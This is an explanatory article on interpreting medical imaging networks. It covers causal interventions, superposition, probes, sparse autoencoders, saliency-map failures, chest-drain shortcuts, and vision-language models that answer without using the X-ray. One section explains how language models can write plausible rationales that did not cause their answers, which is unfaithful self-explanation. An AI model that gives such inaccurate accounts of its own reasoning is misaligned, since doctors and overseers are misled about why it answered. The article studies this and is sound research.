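# Explaining what inside a neural network causes its prediction, and how far such explanations are from clinical use

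## What it means to explain a prediction by its internal causes

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a chest X-ray, into an output, such as a probability of disease, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Those steps depend on numbers called weights, which an algorithm sets during training. The algorithm compares the network's outputs with known diagnoses over many thousands of examples and adjusts the weights until the errors shrink. The finished network can be accurate even though its developers cannot tell which steps produced a given answer. Interpretability research aims to explain how the network reaches its answers. One branch, called mechanistic or causal interpretability, studies the quantities the network computes between input and output.

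### From an image to a score

An X-ray enters the network as a grid of brightness values. The first layer multiplies small patches of the grid by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each resulting number is an activation, and researchers usually call the unit that outputs it a neuron. Each later layer does the same to the activations of the layer before it.

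The final step is easier to follow. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) examined networks that detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. In DenseNet-121, a common design for this work, the second-to-last layer has 1,024 activations per image. For each condition, the prediction layer multiplies those activations by a set of weights, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

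Anyone with the model file can print all 1,024 activations, every activation before them and every weight. But as Glocker and colleagues point out, these numbers have no meaning that a person can read. If activation 517 equals 0.8 for some patient, nothing in the file indicates whether the 0.8 records fluid in the chest, the patient's age or the make of the scanner. A printout also doesn't show which activations affected the answer. An explanation has to pick out a few quantities, identify what they stand for and show that the answer depended on them.

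### Changing one activation

There is a direct test of dependence. Keep the image fixed, change one activation, let the rest of the network run as usual and measure the output again. An internal cause is an activation, or a group of activations, whose change would change the prediction while the input stays the same. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, take the formal version from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies the intermediate steps between a cause and its effect. They measure the importance of an activation by its indirect effect:

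$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z$ the activation, $z_1$ its natural value, $z_2$ the value the researcher replaces it with, and $m$ a measure of the output, such as the score for a disease. The "do" marks a value that someone set rather than one that occurred naturally.

A small invented classifier makes this concrete. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and on an X-ray the edge of the lung appears displaced from the ribs. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and the tube is visible on the X-ray as well. Suppose a classifier has just two internal units, each of which outputs 1 or 0, and computes

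$$\text{score} = 2 \times (\text{chest drain visible}) + 1 \times (\text{lung edge displaced}) - 1$$

It flags a pneumothorax whenever the score is above 0.

| Patient | Drain unit | Edge unit | Score | Score with drain unit set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain in place | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Collapsed lung, not yet treated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lung re-expanded, drain still in place | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
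| No collapse, no drain | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The treated patient in the top row scores 2, and the classifier correctly flags a pneumothorax. Setting the drain unit to zero lowers the score to 0 and removes the flag, while setting the edge unit to zero lowers it only to 1 and leaves the flag in place. The classifier therefore reached the correct answer mainly from evidence of treatment, which shows that a doctor had already made the diagnosis.

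The size of the effect depends on the replacement value. Zero has a plain meaning here (no drain), but a researcher might instead use the average over a population. If half the patients had drains, the average would be 0.5, the treated patient's score would fall to 1 and the indirect effect would be 1 instead of 2. A researcher could also copy the value from a different patient's run, which is called activation patching. The effect also varies from patient to patient. Setting the drain unit to zero does nothing for the untreated patient in the second row, because the unit was already zero. So the claim that "the drain unit causes the prediction" always refers to a particular set of images.

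### Why one neuron responds to several things

The toy classifier has one unit for the drain and one for the lung edge, but in real networks a neuron rarely responds to just one property. In *Beyond Explainability*, Khosravi gives the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that might respond both to pneumothorax and to pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own pattern of activity across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap. Mueller and colleagues describe how a layer of *n* neurons can encode far more than *n* properties this way, provided that only a few are present in any one input.

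Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three findings: a drain, a displaced lung edge and a pacemaker. Training could produce the activations (1, 0) for the drain, (−0.5, 0.87) for the edge and (−0.5, −0.87) for the pacemaker, which point in three directions at equal angles. To read each finding, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that finding's pair of numbers and adds the results. A drain alone gives a reading of 1 for the drain and −0.5 for each of the other two, and replacing negative readings with zero removes those two. But if all three findings occur together, their activations add up to zero and the layer outputs nothing, so this method works only if the findings rarely occur together.

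This complicates the zeroing experiment. Setting the first neuron to zero removes the drain reading, as intended, but in a patient who has only a displaced lung edge, it also cuts the edge reading from 1 to about 0.75. A researcher who took the first neuron for "the drain neuron" would attribute some of the lung edge's effect to the drain.

Experiments can measure how widely a network spreads information about a finding. *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) examines a network that turns a CT scan into 1,152 activations. The ten most informative activations for each finding predicted 18 chest findings about as well as all 1,152, while the single best one did noticeably worse. Some related findings shared activations. These results suggest that the network doesn't use one neuron per finding, but doesn't spread each finding evenly across the layer either.

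Because of superposition, researchers often look for features (directions across many neurons) instead of single neurons. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists features whose descriptions include chest tube placement or removal, so the toy example's drain unit has at least a rough counterpart in a real radiology model.

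### Reading the numbers

Suppose we run the toy classifier on 20 patients. Ten have a collapsed lung, and eight of those already have a drain. The other ten have no collapse, though one still has a drain from earlier treatment. The classifier flags the eight patients who have both a collapsed lung and a drain, and wrongly flags the one who has only a drain.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Both depend on the threshold the developer chooses. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ten patients with a collapse and ten without make 100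 pairs, and the patient with the collapse scores higher in 98 of them, so the AUROC is 0.98.

That looks superb, and yet both of the patients whom the classifier missed are the untreated ones, for whom the diagnosis matters most. Its sensitivity among untreated patients is 0 of 2. (Lowering the threshold to −0.5 would catch both without any new false alarms, but nobody would think to do so from the headline figure.)

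*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the errors of a real network, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and found a similar problem. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, so the overall figure mostly reflected the easier group. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a smaller gap, with 0.85 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

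All such figures come from a sample, and a 95% confidence interval indicates how far chance could have moved them. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval runs from roughly 44% to 97% for a sensitivity of 8 out of 10, and narrows to about 71% to 87% for 80 out of 100.

In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) compared their algorithm's performance on patients with and without a chest tube at one German hospital. An early version reached an AUROC of 0.601 (0.555 to 0.647) for patients without a tube and 0.767 (0.744 to 0.791) for patients with one. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A later version, whose training images had the displaced lung edge outlined in every positive case, scored 0.831 and 0.892. The gap fell from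 0.166 to 0.061, but this version also trained on images from additional hospitals, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

These comparisons between groups of patients make it likely that the networks relied on drains, but they do not identify which activations inside the networks carried the signal or what would happen if someone changed them.

### Four claims that people run together

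Someone who says a model "looks at the drain" may mean that the network contains information about the drain, that it uses this information to make its prediction, that the signal reflects the disease, or that knowing this improves care. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

To test whether a network contains some piece of information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input. If the probe succeeds on new images, the activations contain the information. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) applied this test to RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays. Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Probes recovered patients' sex from RAD-DINO's activations with an AUROC of 1.00, age with 0.90 and race with 0.78.

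A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. If the toy classifier had a third unit that recorded the patient's sex, with a weight of 0 in the score, a probe could read sex from that unit perfectly, but changing the unit would never alter a prediction. Glocker and colleagues make the same argument about race in disease-detection models. They compare the probe to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity, so a negative result rules out use, but a positive result doesn't establish it. Showing that the network uses the information requires intervening on the activations and seeing the output change.

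Researchers themselves blur this distinction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. This proportion is only indicative, because the study was a pilot and relied on a judgement about what verbs such as "encodes" imply. The paper adds that a successful intervention shows that changing a component can shift the output, but not whether other components could do the same job.

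A network can also contain good information about the disease but use it badly. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a classifier on X-rays in which drains and pneumothorax usually appeared together, then tested it on images where they did not. Its AUROC was 0.23, worse than guessing, because patients with a drain and no pneumothorax tended to score higher than patients with a pneumothorax and no drain. Without changing the network, they then rescaled the final scores separately for images with and without a drain, and the AUROC rose to 0.73.

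The toy classifier behaves the same way. It gives a score of 1 to the patient whose lung has re-expanded and 0 to the untreated patient, and subtracting 2 from the score of everyone with a drain puts them in the right order. This correction works only if someone knows whether each new image shows a drain. The test set held only 100 images, so the exact values are imprecise, but a jump of that size is hard to explain unless the network had retained information about the disease.

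A network's internals cannot show whether a signal reflects the disease. Intervention proves that the toy classifier uses its drain unit, but a drain is a treatment, not a feature of the disease. The evidence has to come from medical knowledge, independent measurements of the disease, and patients who have only the cue or only the disease. Newer models need this check too. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, was one of the top-ranked concepts for a model asked to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. Such cues are shortcuts that predict the label because a doctor already suspected illness.

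Testing whether an explanation improves care requires comparing decisions or outcomes with and without it. A radiologist who learns that a model's flag was based on the drain might rightly discount the flag, or might lose time without changing the decision. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about looking inside medical models, but in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* they class the features they find as auditing tools, which do not establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

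### The stages of clinical deployment

Developers usually first test a medical prediction tool retrospectively, on existing records. For example, Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, had radiologists annotate 13,292 X-rays, 3,107 of them with a pneumothorax, and used these to train and evaluate networks. Such tests are quick and put no patient at risk, but the developers choose the mix of cases, which affects how often a flag is correct. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the toy classifier is right in 8 of every 9 flags when half the patients have a collapsed lung. When only 10 of 1,000 patients have one, it gives 8 correct flags and 99 false ones.

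In a prospective study, researchers write the plan before collecting data and then follow patients while the tool is in use, so they can measure its effects on care. Rueckel and colleagues found that X-rays with a pneumothorax waited an average of an hour and a half for a radiologist's report, although an experienced reader needs only a minute or two per image. They suggest that software could move urgent images to the front of the queue. They cannot tell from archived images whether it would, or whether patients would then get treatment sooner.

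Regulatory authorisation is legal permission to market a tool for a stated medical purpose, which a regulator grants after reviewing the manufacturer's evidence. Routine use follows, when hospitals run the tool on everyday patients. The mix of patients, the scanners and the treatment habits may differ from those in any earlier study. In an emergency department, for example, many patients with a collapsed lung have their X-ray before anyone inserts a drain. The toy classifier would score each of those X-rays 0 and flag none of them.

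## The explanations doctors see today: heat maps and written reasons

If image-reading software explains its answer to doctors at all, it usually shows a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the image some method scores as important to the prediction. Doctors don't see the network's activations. Tools that work from blood tests or patient records tend to list the variables with a score beside each, and newer systems built on language models write out their reasons in sentences. Much of the appeal of heat maps and lists of scores is that developers can add them to a finished network without retraining it.

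### Gradients

The simplest heat map rests on small changes. If one pixel became slightly brighter and everything else stayed the same, the score would rise or fall a little, and the rate at which it moves is the gradient for that pixel. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write this as

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the image and $S$ is the network's score. For an image of just two pixels and a score of $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, the gradient is (3, 0.5), so the first pixel looks six times as important as the second. In a deep network, the calculation runs backwards from the score through every layer to the pixels, and the program then colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

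A gradient can be zero for a pixel that matters. Suppose the score rises with a pixel's brightness until both reach 1, and then levels off. At a brightness of 2 a small change does nothing, so the gradient is 0, even though blacking out the pixel would take the score from 1 to 0. A variant called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image $b$ to the real one. If $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$, the value $V_i$ that the pixel receives is its change in brightness times that average:

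$$V_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\,dt$$

If the baseline is black, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. The brightness changes by 2, so the pixel gets a value of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is exactly how much the score would drop if the pixel were turned black. But the baseline must represent the absence of what the network responds to. Black is an awkward baseline for detecting a collapsed lung, because the sign of a collapse is escaped air, which also looks black on an X-ray.

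Other variants are mostly meant to make the heat map cleaner. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as the calculation passes back through the layers.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced the most familiar medical heat map in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It uses the last convolutional layer of the network instead of the pixels. A convolutional layer slides small sets of weights across the image, and each set produces a grid of activations, called a channel, that keeps a rough record of position. In DenseNet-121, the chest X-ray network from the previous section, an image 224 pixels wide ends up as 1,024 channels of 7 by 7 activations. Grad-CAM gives each channel $k$ a weight and then adds the channels together:

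$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The weight $\alpha_k$ is how much a small increase at one position in the channel changes the score, averaged over all positions. The heat $L_{ij}$ is the weighted sum of the channels' activations at each position, with negative sums set to zero. The heat map for DenseNet-121 has only 49 cells, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth colours that a doctor sees come from enlarging it.

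Grad-CAM starts from internal activations, but it sums them over channels, so the heat map doesn't show which channels mattered. For example, a network might have a drain channel with a weight of 2 and a lung-edge channel with a weight of 1. In one patient, a cell near the top of the lung has an activation of 1 in both channels, which gives a heat of 3. In another patient, the same cell has a drain activation of 1.5 and no lung-edge activation, which also gives 3. Both heat maps have the same bright spot, although the first prediction relied partly on the disease and the second only on its treatment.

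### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, they divide a prediction among the model's inputs. The calculation adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages those changes over every possible order.

The toy classifier from the previous section starts with a score of −1, then adds 2 for a visible drain and 1 for a displaced lung edge. Here the two findings are its inputs, and the logistic function converts the possible scores of −1, 0, 1 and 2 to probabilities of 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. For a patient with both findings, there are two orders in which to consider them.

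| Order | Added by the drain | Added by the lung edge |
|---|---|---|
| Drain first | 0.46 (from 0.27 to 0.73) | 0.15 (from 0.73 to 0.88) |
| Lung edge first | 0.38 (from 0.50 to 0.88) | 0.23 (from 0.27 to 0.50) |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The two values add up to 0.61, the full difference between 0.27 and 0.88. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so in practice people use approximations such as Lundberg and Lee's SHAP. SHAP estimates importance from repeated changes to the input and works with any kind of model, according to *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*.

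That flexibility is also why Shapley values can't be used to identify an internal cause. Imagine a second network that has a separate unit for each of the four combinations of findings and stores the right probability in each. It works differently from the first network, but its Shapley values are the same because the method only uses inputs and outputs. Gradients with respect to the pixels have the same limit, because two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, however they compute it.

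### Scrambling the network

A heat map could still be useful without identifying an internal cause, as long as it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this dependence by replacing an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and making new heat maps at each stage. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a heat map that explains the original network should change.

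The gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however much of the network was random, and so did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are made by multiplying guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. In the integrated gradients maps, the pattern of positive and negative values lost its correlation with the original almost immediately. A person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several rounds of scrambling, because the formula multiplies by the input image. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using a network, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heat maps.

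In a second test they shuffled the labels before training. The networks memorised the random labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. The medical equivalent would be to train a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and get the same explanations as before.

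In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) repeated the weight test on chest X-rays with eight methods. Five failed on a set of pneumothorax images and two on a set of pneumonia images. Grad-CAM passed on both, consistent with the earlier result, but so did guided backpropagation.

The disagreement may come from the threshold for passing. Arun and colleagues passed a method if scrambling the network's weights made its maps less similar to the originals than maps of randomly paired images were to each other. Chest X-rays look rather alike, so their maps probably do too, which makes the test easier to pass. Grad-CAM has a better record than most methods, but passing only shows that the map depends on the weights in some way. Even a map that depends on every weight could mislead a doctor about what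 the network responded to.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists

Many medical papers use heat maps to show where the disease is, so Arun and colleagues also measured how well the maps matched outlines of the abnormality. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of highlighted pixels that fall inside the outline with the share of the outline that the map highlights. A perfect score is 1.

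For pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained to draw outlines scored 0.404. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a network trained to draw boxes scored 0.596. A single average of all the training outlines, identical for every patient, scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia. Only XRAI did significantly better than that average, and XRAI had failed the weight test on both collections.

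In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and their colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten conditions, including fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. The heat maps were consistently worse than the radiologists at locating the abnormality, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* summarises the study and reports that Grad-CAM did best, though all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark.

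A heat map may match the outline poorly because it misrepresents what the network used, or because the network relied on the wrong part of the image. These scores can't distinguish between the two. If a classifier relies on chest drains, an accurate heat map would highlight the tube and score badly against an outline of the escaped air.

The same doubt applies to another test by Arun and colleagues, who trained the same network design twice and compared the heat maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the methods scored between 0.176 and 0.643 for pneumothorax. Some of the difference between the heat maps may reflect a real difference between the two networks, which can learn to rely on different cues.

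Overlap is sometimes much better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' outlines of tumours on 912 CT images. On average, the area they shared was 72% of the total area covered by either. Grad-CAM may do better here because a tumour is usually a compact blob, while the air around a collapsed lung often forms a thin rim along the ribs, which Grad-CAM's coarse grid can't trace.

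### The "false hope" argument and the reply to it

Supporters of explainable AI in medicine expect it to build trust among staff, show how decisions are made and help reduce bias. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to provide these benefits for decisions about individual patients. They recommend thoroughly testing the model's performance instead, and caution against requiring explainability.

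A pneumothorax case shows the gap they worry about. A heat map covers the upper part of the lung, where both the displaced edge and the drain are visible. A radiologist who expects the software to look for the edge will probably take the map as confirmation that it did. But the map would have looked the same if the network had responded to the drain, so the explanation came from the radiologist. Babic and colleagues call this false impression of understanding the system better "ersatz understanding", as Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports. Doctors' approval of a method doesn't protect against this either. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, but in Adebayo and colleagues' test, that method's maps stayed much the same after the whole network was scrambled.

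Defenders of heat maps reply that they still expose gross errors. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, for example, presents heat maps for X-rays that one network had correctly classified as COVID-19. The maps consistently highlighted clinically relevant areas, often the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but the finer, gradient-based ones also highlighted heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations on the image. Sicker patients are more likely to have wires and tubes, so the network may have been using signs of intensive treatment. A review of only the network's errors would have missed these cases, because the predictions were correct.

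Clinics already use heat maps as a quality check on software that reads chest X-rays, according to the Harvard article.

A network can be unreliable even when its heat maps look clean. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories. They rated the maps 4.39 out of 5 on average for clinical plausibility and noticed attention to artefacts in 9 of them. Those nine maps are worth investigating, but the high score is much less informative. Plausibility measures whether a map looks right to a doctor, and the experiment with shuffled labels shows that a map can look right when the network has learned nothing useful. Some shortcuts also have no specific location for a map to highlight. If one hospital's scanner makes the whole image slightly darker and that hospital sees more severe cases, the network can use the overall darkness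 without any highlighted region revealing it.

Performance testing can also miss shortcuts, though. Suppose a developer tests the toy classifier at five new hospitals, and all five put in a drain before taking most of the archived X-rays. The classifier will do well at all five. *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* notes that DeGrave and colleagues made this kind of objection about COVID-19 models, arguing that testing on outside data is not enough without examining what the model uses. So the "false hope" argument is convincing for the individual patient, where a doctor has one heat map and no way to check it. It is weaker against developers using heat maps to look for shortcuts, because a developer who sees a highlighted drain can test cases with and without one, as the studies in the previous section did.

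### Chest X-ray models that don't always need the X-ray

Vision-language models take an image and a question, and answer in words. The question gives them a possible shortcut that older classifiers lacked. If most questions that name a finding come with an X-ray that shows it, a model can do well by answering yes.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested this on eight systems with 2,548 yes-or-no questions. They kept each question fixed and changed the image. In one version, the new X-ray came from another patient who also had the finding (or also lacked it), so a perfect reader would change 0% of its correct answers. In another, it came from a patient with the opposite status, so a perfect reader would change 100% of them.

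| System | Accuracy on all questions | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed | Correct answers changed, same status | Correct answers changed, opposite status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 63.4% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 61.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 48.9% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
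| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55.3% | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, gave only yes answers. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when the finding changed. The other three models that received both image and question used the image, but each kept about half of its originally correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct.

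The last row is the most awkward for anyone who relies on benchmark scores, because a model given no X-rays scored higher than two of the three models that used the images. On a subset of 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, higher than all three.

Lotfinia and colleagues also checked whether the models used the right part of the image. Radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings in those 452 cases, and the researchers blacked out one box at a time. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 17.5% of Qwen's. Blacking out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror position in the other half of the chest, changed 15.3%, 9.6% and 13.5%, respectively. The marked region mattered more, but most correct answers did not change when it was hidden. Some of those answers may still have been based on the finding, because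 176 of the cases came from X-rays with more than one box for it, and the other boxes stayed visible. On X-rays with only one box, however, blacking it out changed even fewer of Qwen's correct answers (13.3%).

Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. All eight are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so these rates may not hold for the strongest commercial models. The method would work on those too, because it only requires changing the image and asking the model again.

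### Why written reasons may not be the real ones

The models in that test only had to answer yes or no. A doctor might feel safer with a system that also explained its answer, for example by writing that the lung edge is displaced from the ribs. A language model writes such an explanation the same way it writes everything else, one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it computes from the image and the text so far. Training has made the model likely to write the sort of thing that people write. Radiologists who explain a pneumothorax mention the lung edge, so the model will tend to mention it too, whether or not the edge affected its answer. The model never has to look up which activations led to the answer and report them.

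Written reasons can influence a model's answer only if they come before it. If the answer comes first, the model writes the reasons to fit it. If the reasoning comes first, the model computes the answer partly from that reasoning, but the reasoning can still omit other things that affected the answer. For example, a model that tends to answer yes whenever a question names a finding could write three careful sentences about the lungs without mentioning that tendency.

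Suppose the toy classifier had a language model attached to write its reports. For the treated patient with a collapsed lung, the language model might write "the lung edge is displaced". That is true of the patient and medically sound, but it is the wrong reason for the flag, which depended on the drain.

This limits what we can learn by checking the medical content of the reasons. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, on published clinical image challenges. More than a third of its correct answers came with a flawed rationale, most often because it had misread the image. That figure doesn't measure how often the stated reasons were the ones that led to the answer. A model could misread an image and reach the correct diagnosis by luck, in which case the flawed rationale would accurately describe how it got there. It could also give a medically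 correct rationale that had no effect on the answer.

The image swaps give firmer evidence, at least for ruling out reasons. LLaVA-Med answered yes whichever X-ray it received. If it had added that a shadow in the left lung led to this answer, the claim would have been false for every patient, including those who had such a shadow. MedGemma-1.5 and Qwen do use the image, but blacking out the marked region changed none of their correct answers for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. A written reason from either model that cited that region would deserve suspicion, even if a radiologist agreed with it. The model's confidence would not help a doctor identify which correct answers depended on the marked region, since it was no higher for those answers than for the others.

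To test a written reason directly, a researcher has to change the feature it cites and run the model again. If the report cites the lung edge, the researcher can hide the edge. If the answer changes, the edge probably mattered, although hiding part of an image can also change the answer by making the picture look unnatural. If the answer stays the same, the edge was not necessary, but the model may have used a second cue that was enough on its own, such as the drain that is still visible in an image of a treated pneumothorax.

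## Finding what a medical network represents

Blacking out part of an X-ray can show whether that part affected the answer, but not what the network computed from it. To learn that, researchers have to examine the network's activations. If they have a property in mind, such as a chest drain or the patient's sex, they can train a probe to detect it. If they don't, they can use a sparse autoencoder to find recurring patterns in the activations, which a person or a language model then has to name.

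### Training a probe

A researcher first picks a layer, runs a set of images or records through the network and saves the layer's activations for each case. Each case also needs a label, such as "drain" or "no drain". The researcher then splits the cases into a training set and a test set and keeps all of a patient's images on the same side, because otherwise the probe could score well by recognising patients it has already seen. The probe is usually a logistic regression:

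$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ while the network's own weights stay fixed.

The two-neuron layer from the first section represents a drain as (1, 0), a displaced lung edge as (−0.5, 0.87) and a pacemaker as (−0.5, −0.87), and it adds these pairs together when a patient has more than one finding. A probe for the lung edge with $w = (0, 4)$ and $b = -2$ gives a probability of 0.81 for a patient with only a displaced edge and 0.12 for a patient with only a drain. A patient with both has activations of (0.5, 0.87), and the probe again gives 0.81.

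Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful classifier could compute the property from cruder information. But even a simple probe can memorise labels if it has hundreds of weights, and a control task measures how much it does. For a network that reads health records, a researcher could toss a coin for each diagnosis code, label every occurrence of that code with the result and train a second probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can only learn them by memorising which code got which. If the first probe scores 0.90 on the real property and the second scores 0.55 on the coin tosses, the 0.90 mostly reflects how the network organises its information. A second score of 0.88 would make the 0.90 weak evidence that the network represents the property.

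It also helps to compare a probe with a similar classifier that doesn't use the network. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) made this comparison in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* for FlatASCEND, a small network that reads a patient's record as a sequence of coded events, such as lab results and prescriptions. They averaged each of one layer's 384 activations over each record and trained a probe on these averages to predict death in hospital. On the first 48 hours of records from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital data, the probe's AUROC was 0.914. A classifier given only counts of each type of event reached 0.864, so most of what the probe recovered was already easy to read from the raw record.

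The choice of data can also make a probe look better at prediction than it is. When Sainsbury and colleagues used the whole hospital stay instead of the first 48 hours, the AUROC rose to 0.975. But the end of a record can contain comfort-care orders and the withdrawal of treatment, so the probe was probably detecting signs of the outcome that were already in the record.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits up activations

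A probe can only find what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It has an encoder, which turns the activations $h$ into a longer list of feature activations $z$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and researchers call the full set of features a dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two parts:

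$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real and rebuilt activations. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more features than activations could simply copy its input and separate nothing. (It could also cheat by making $z$ tiny and the decoder weights huge, so developers either fix the length of each decoder column or include that length in the penalty.)

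Suppose an autoencoder has learned three features for the two-neuron layer, and the constants $b$ are all zero. The patient has a collapsed lung and a drain, so the layer's activations are (0.5, 0.87).

| Feature | Encoder weights | Encoder result | After ReLU | Added by the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | (1, 0.58) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Lung edge | (0, 1.15) | 1 | 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Pacemaker | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
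| Total | | | | (0.5, 0.87) |

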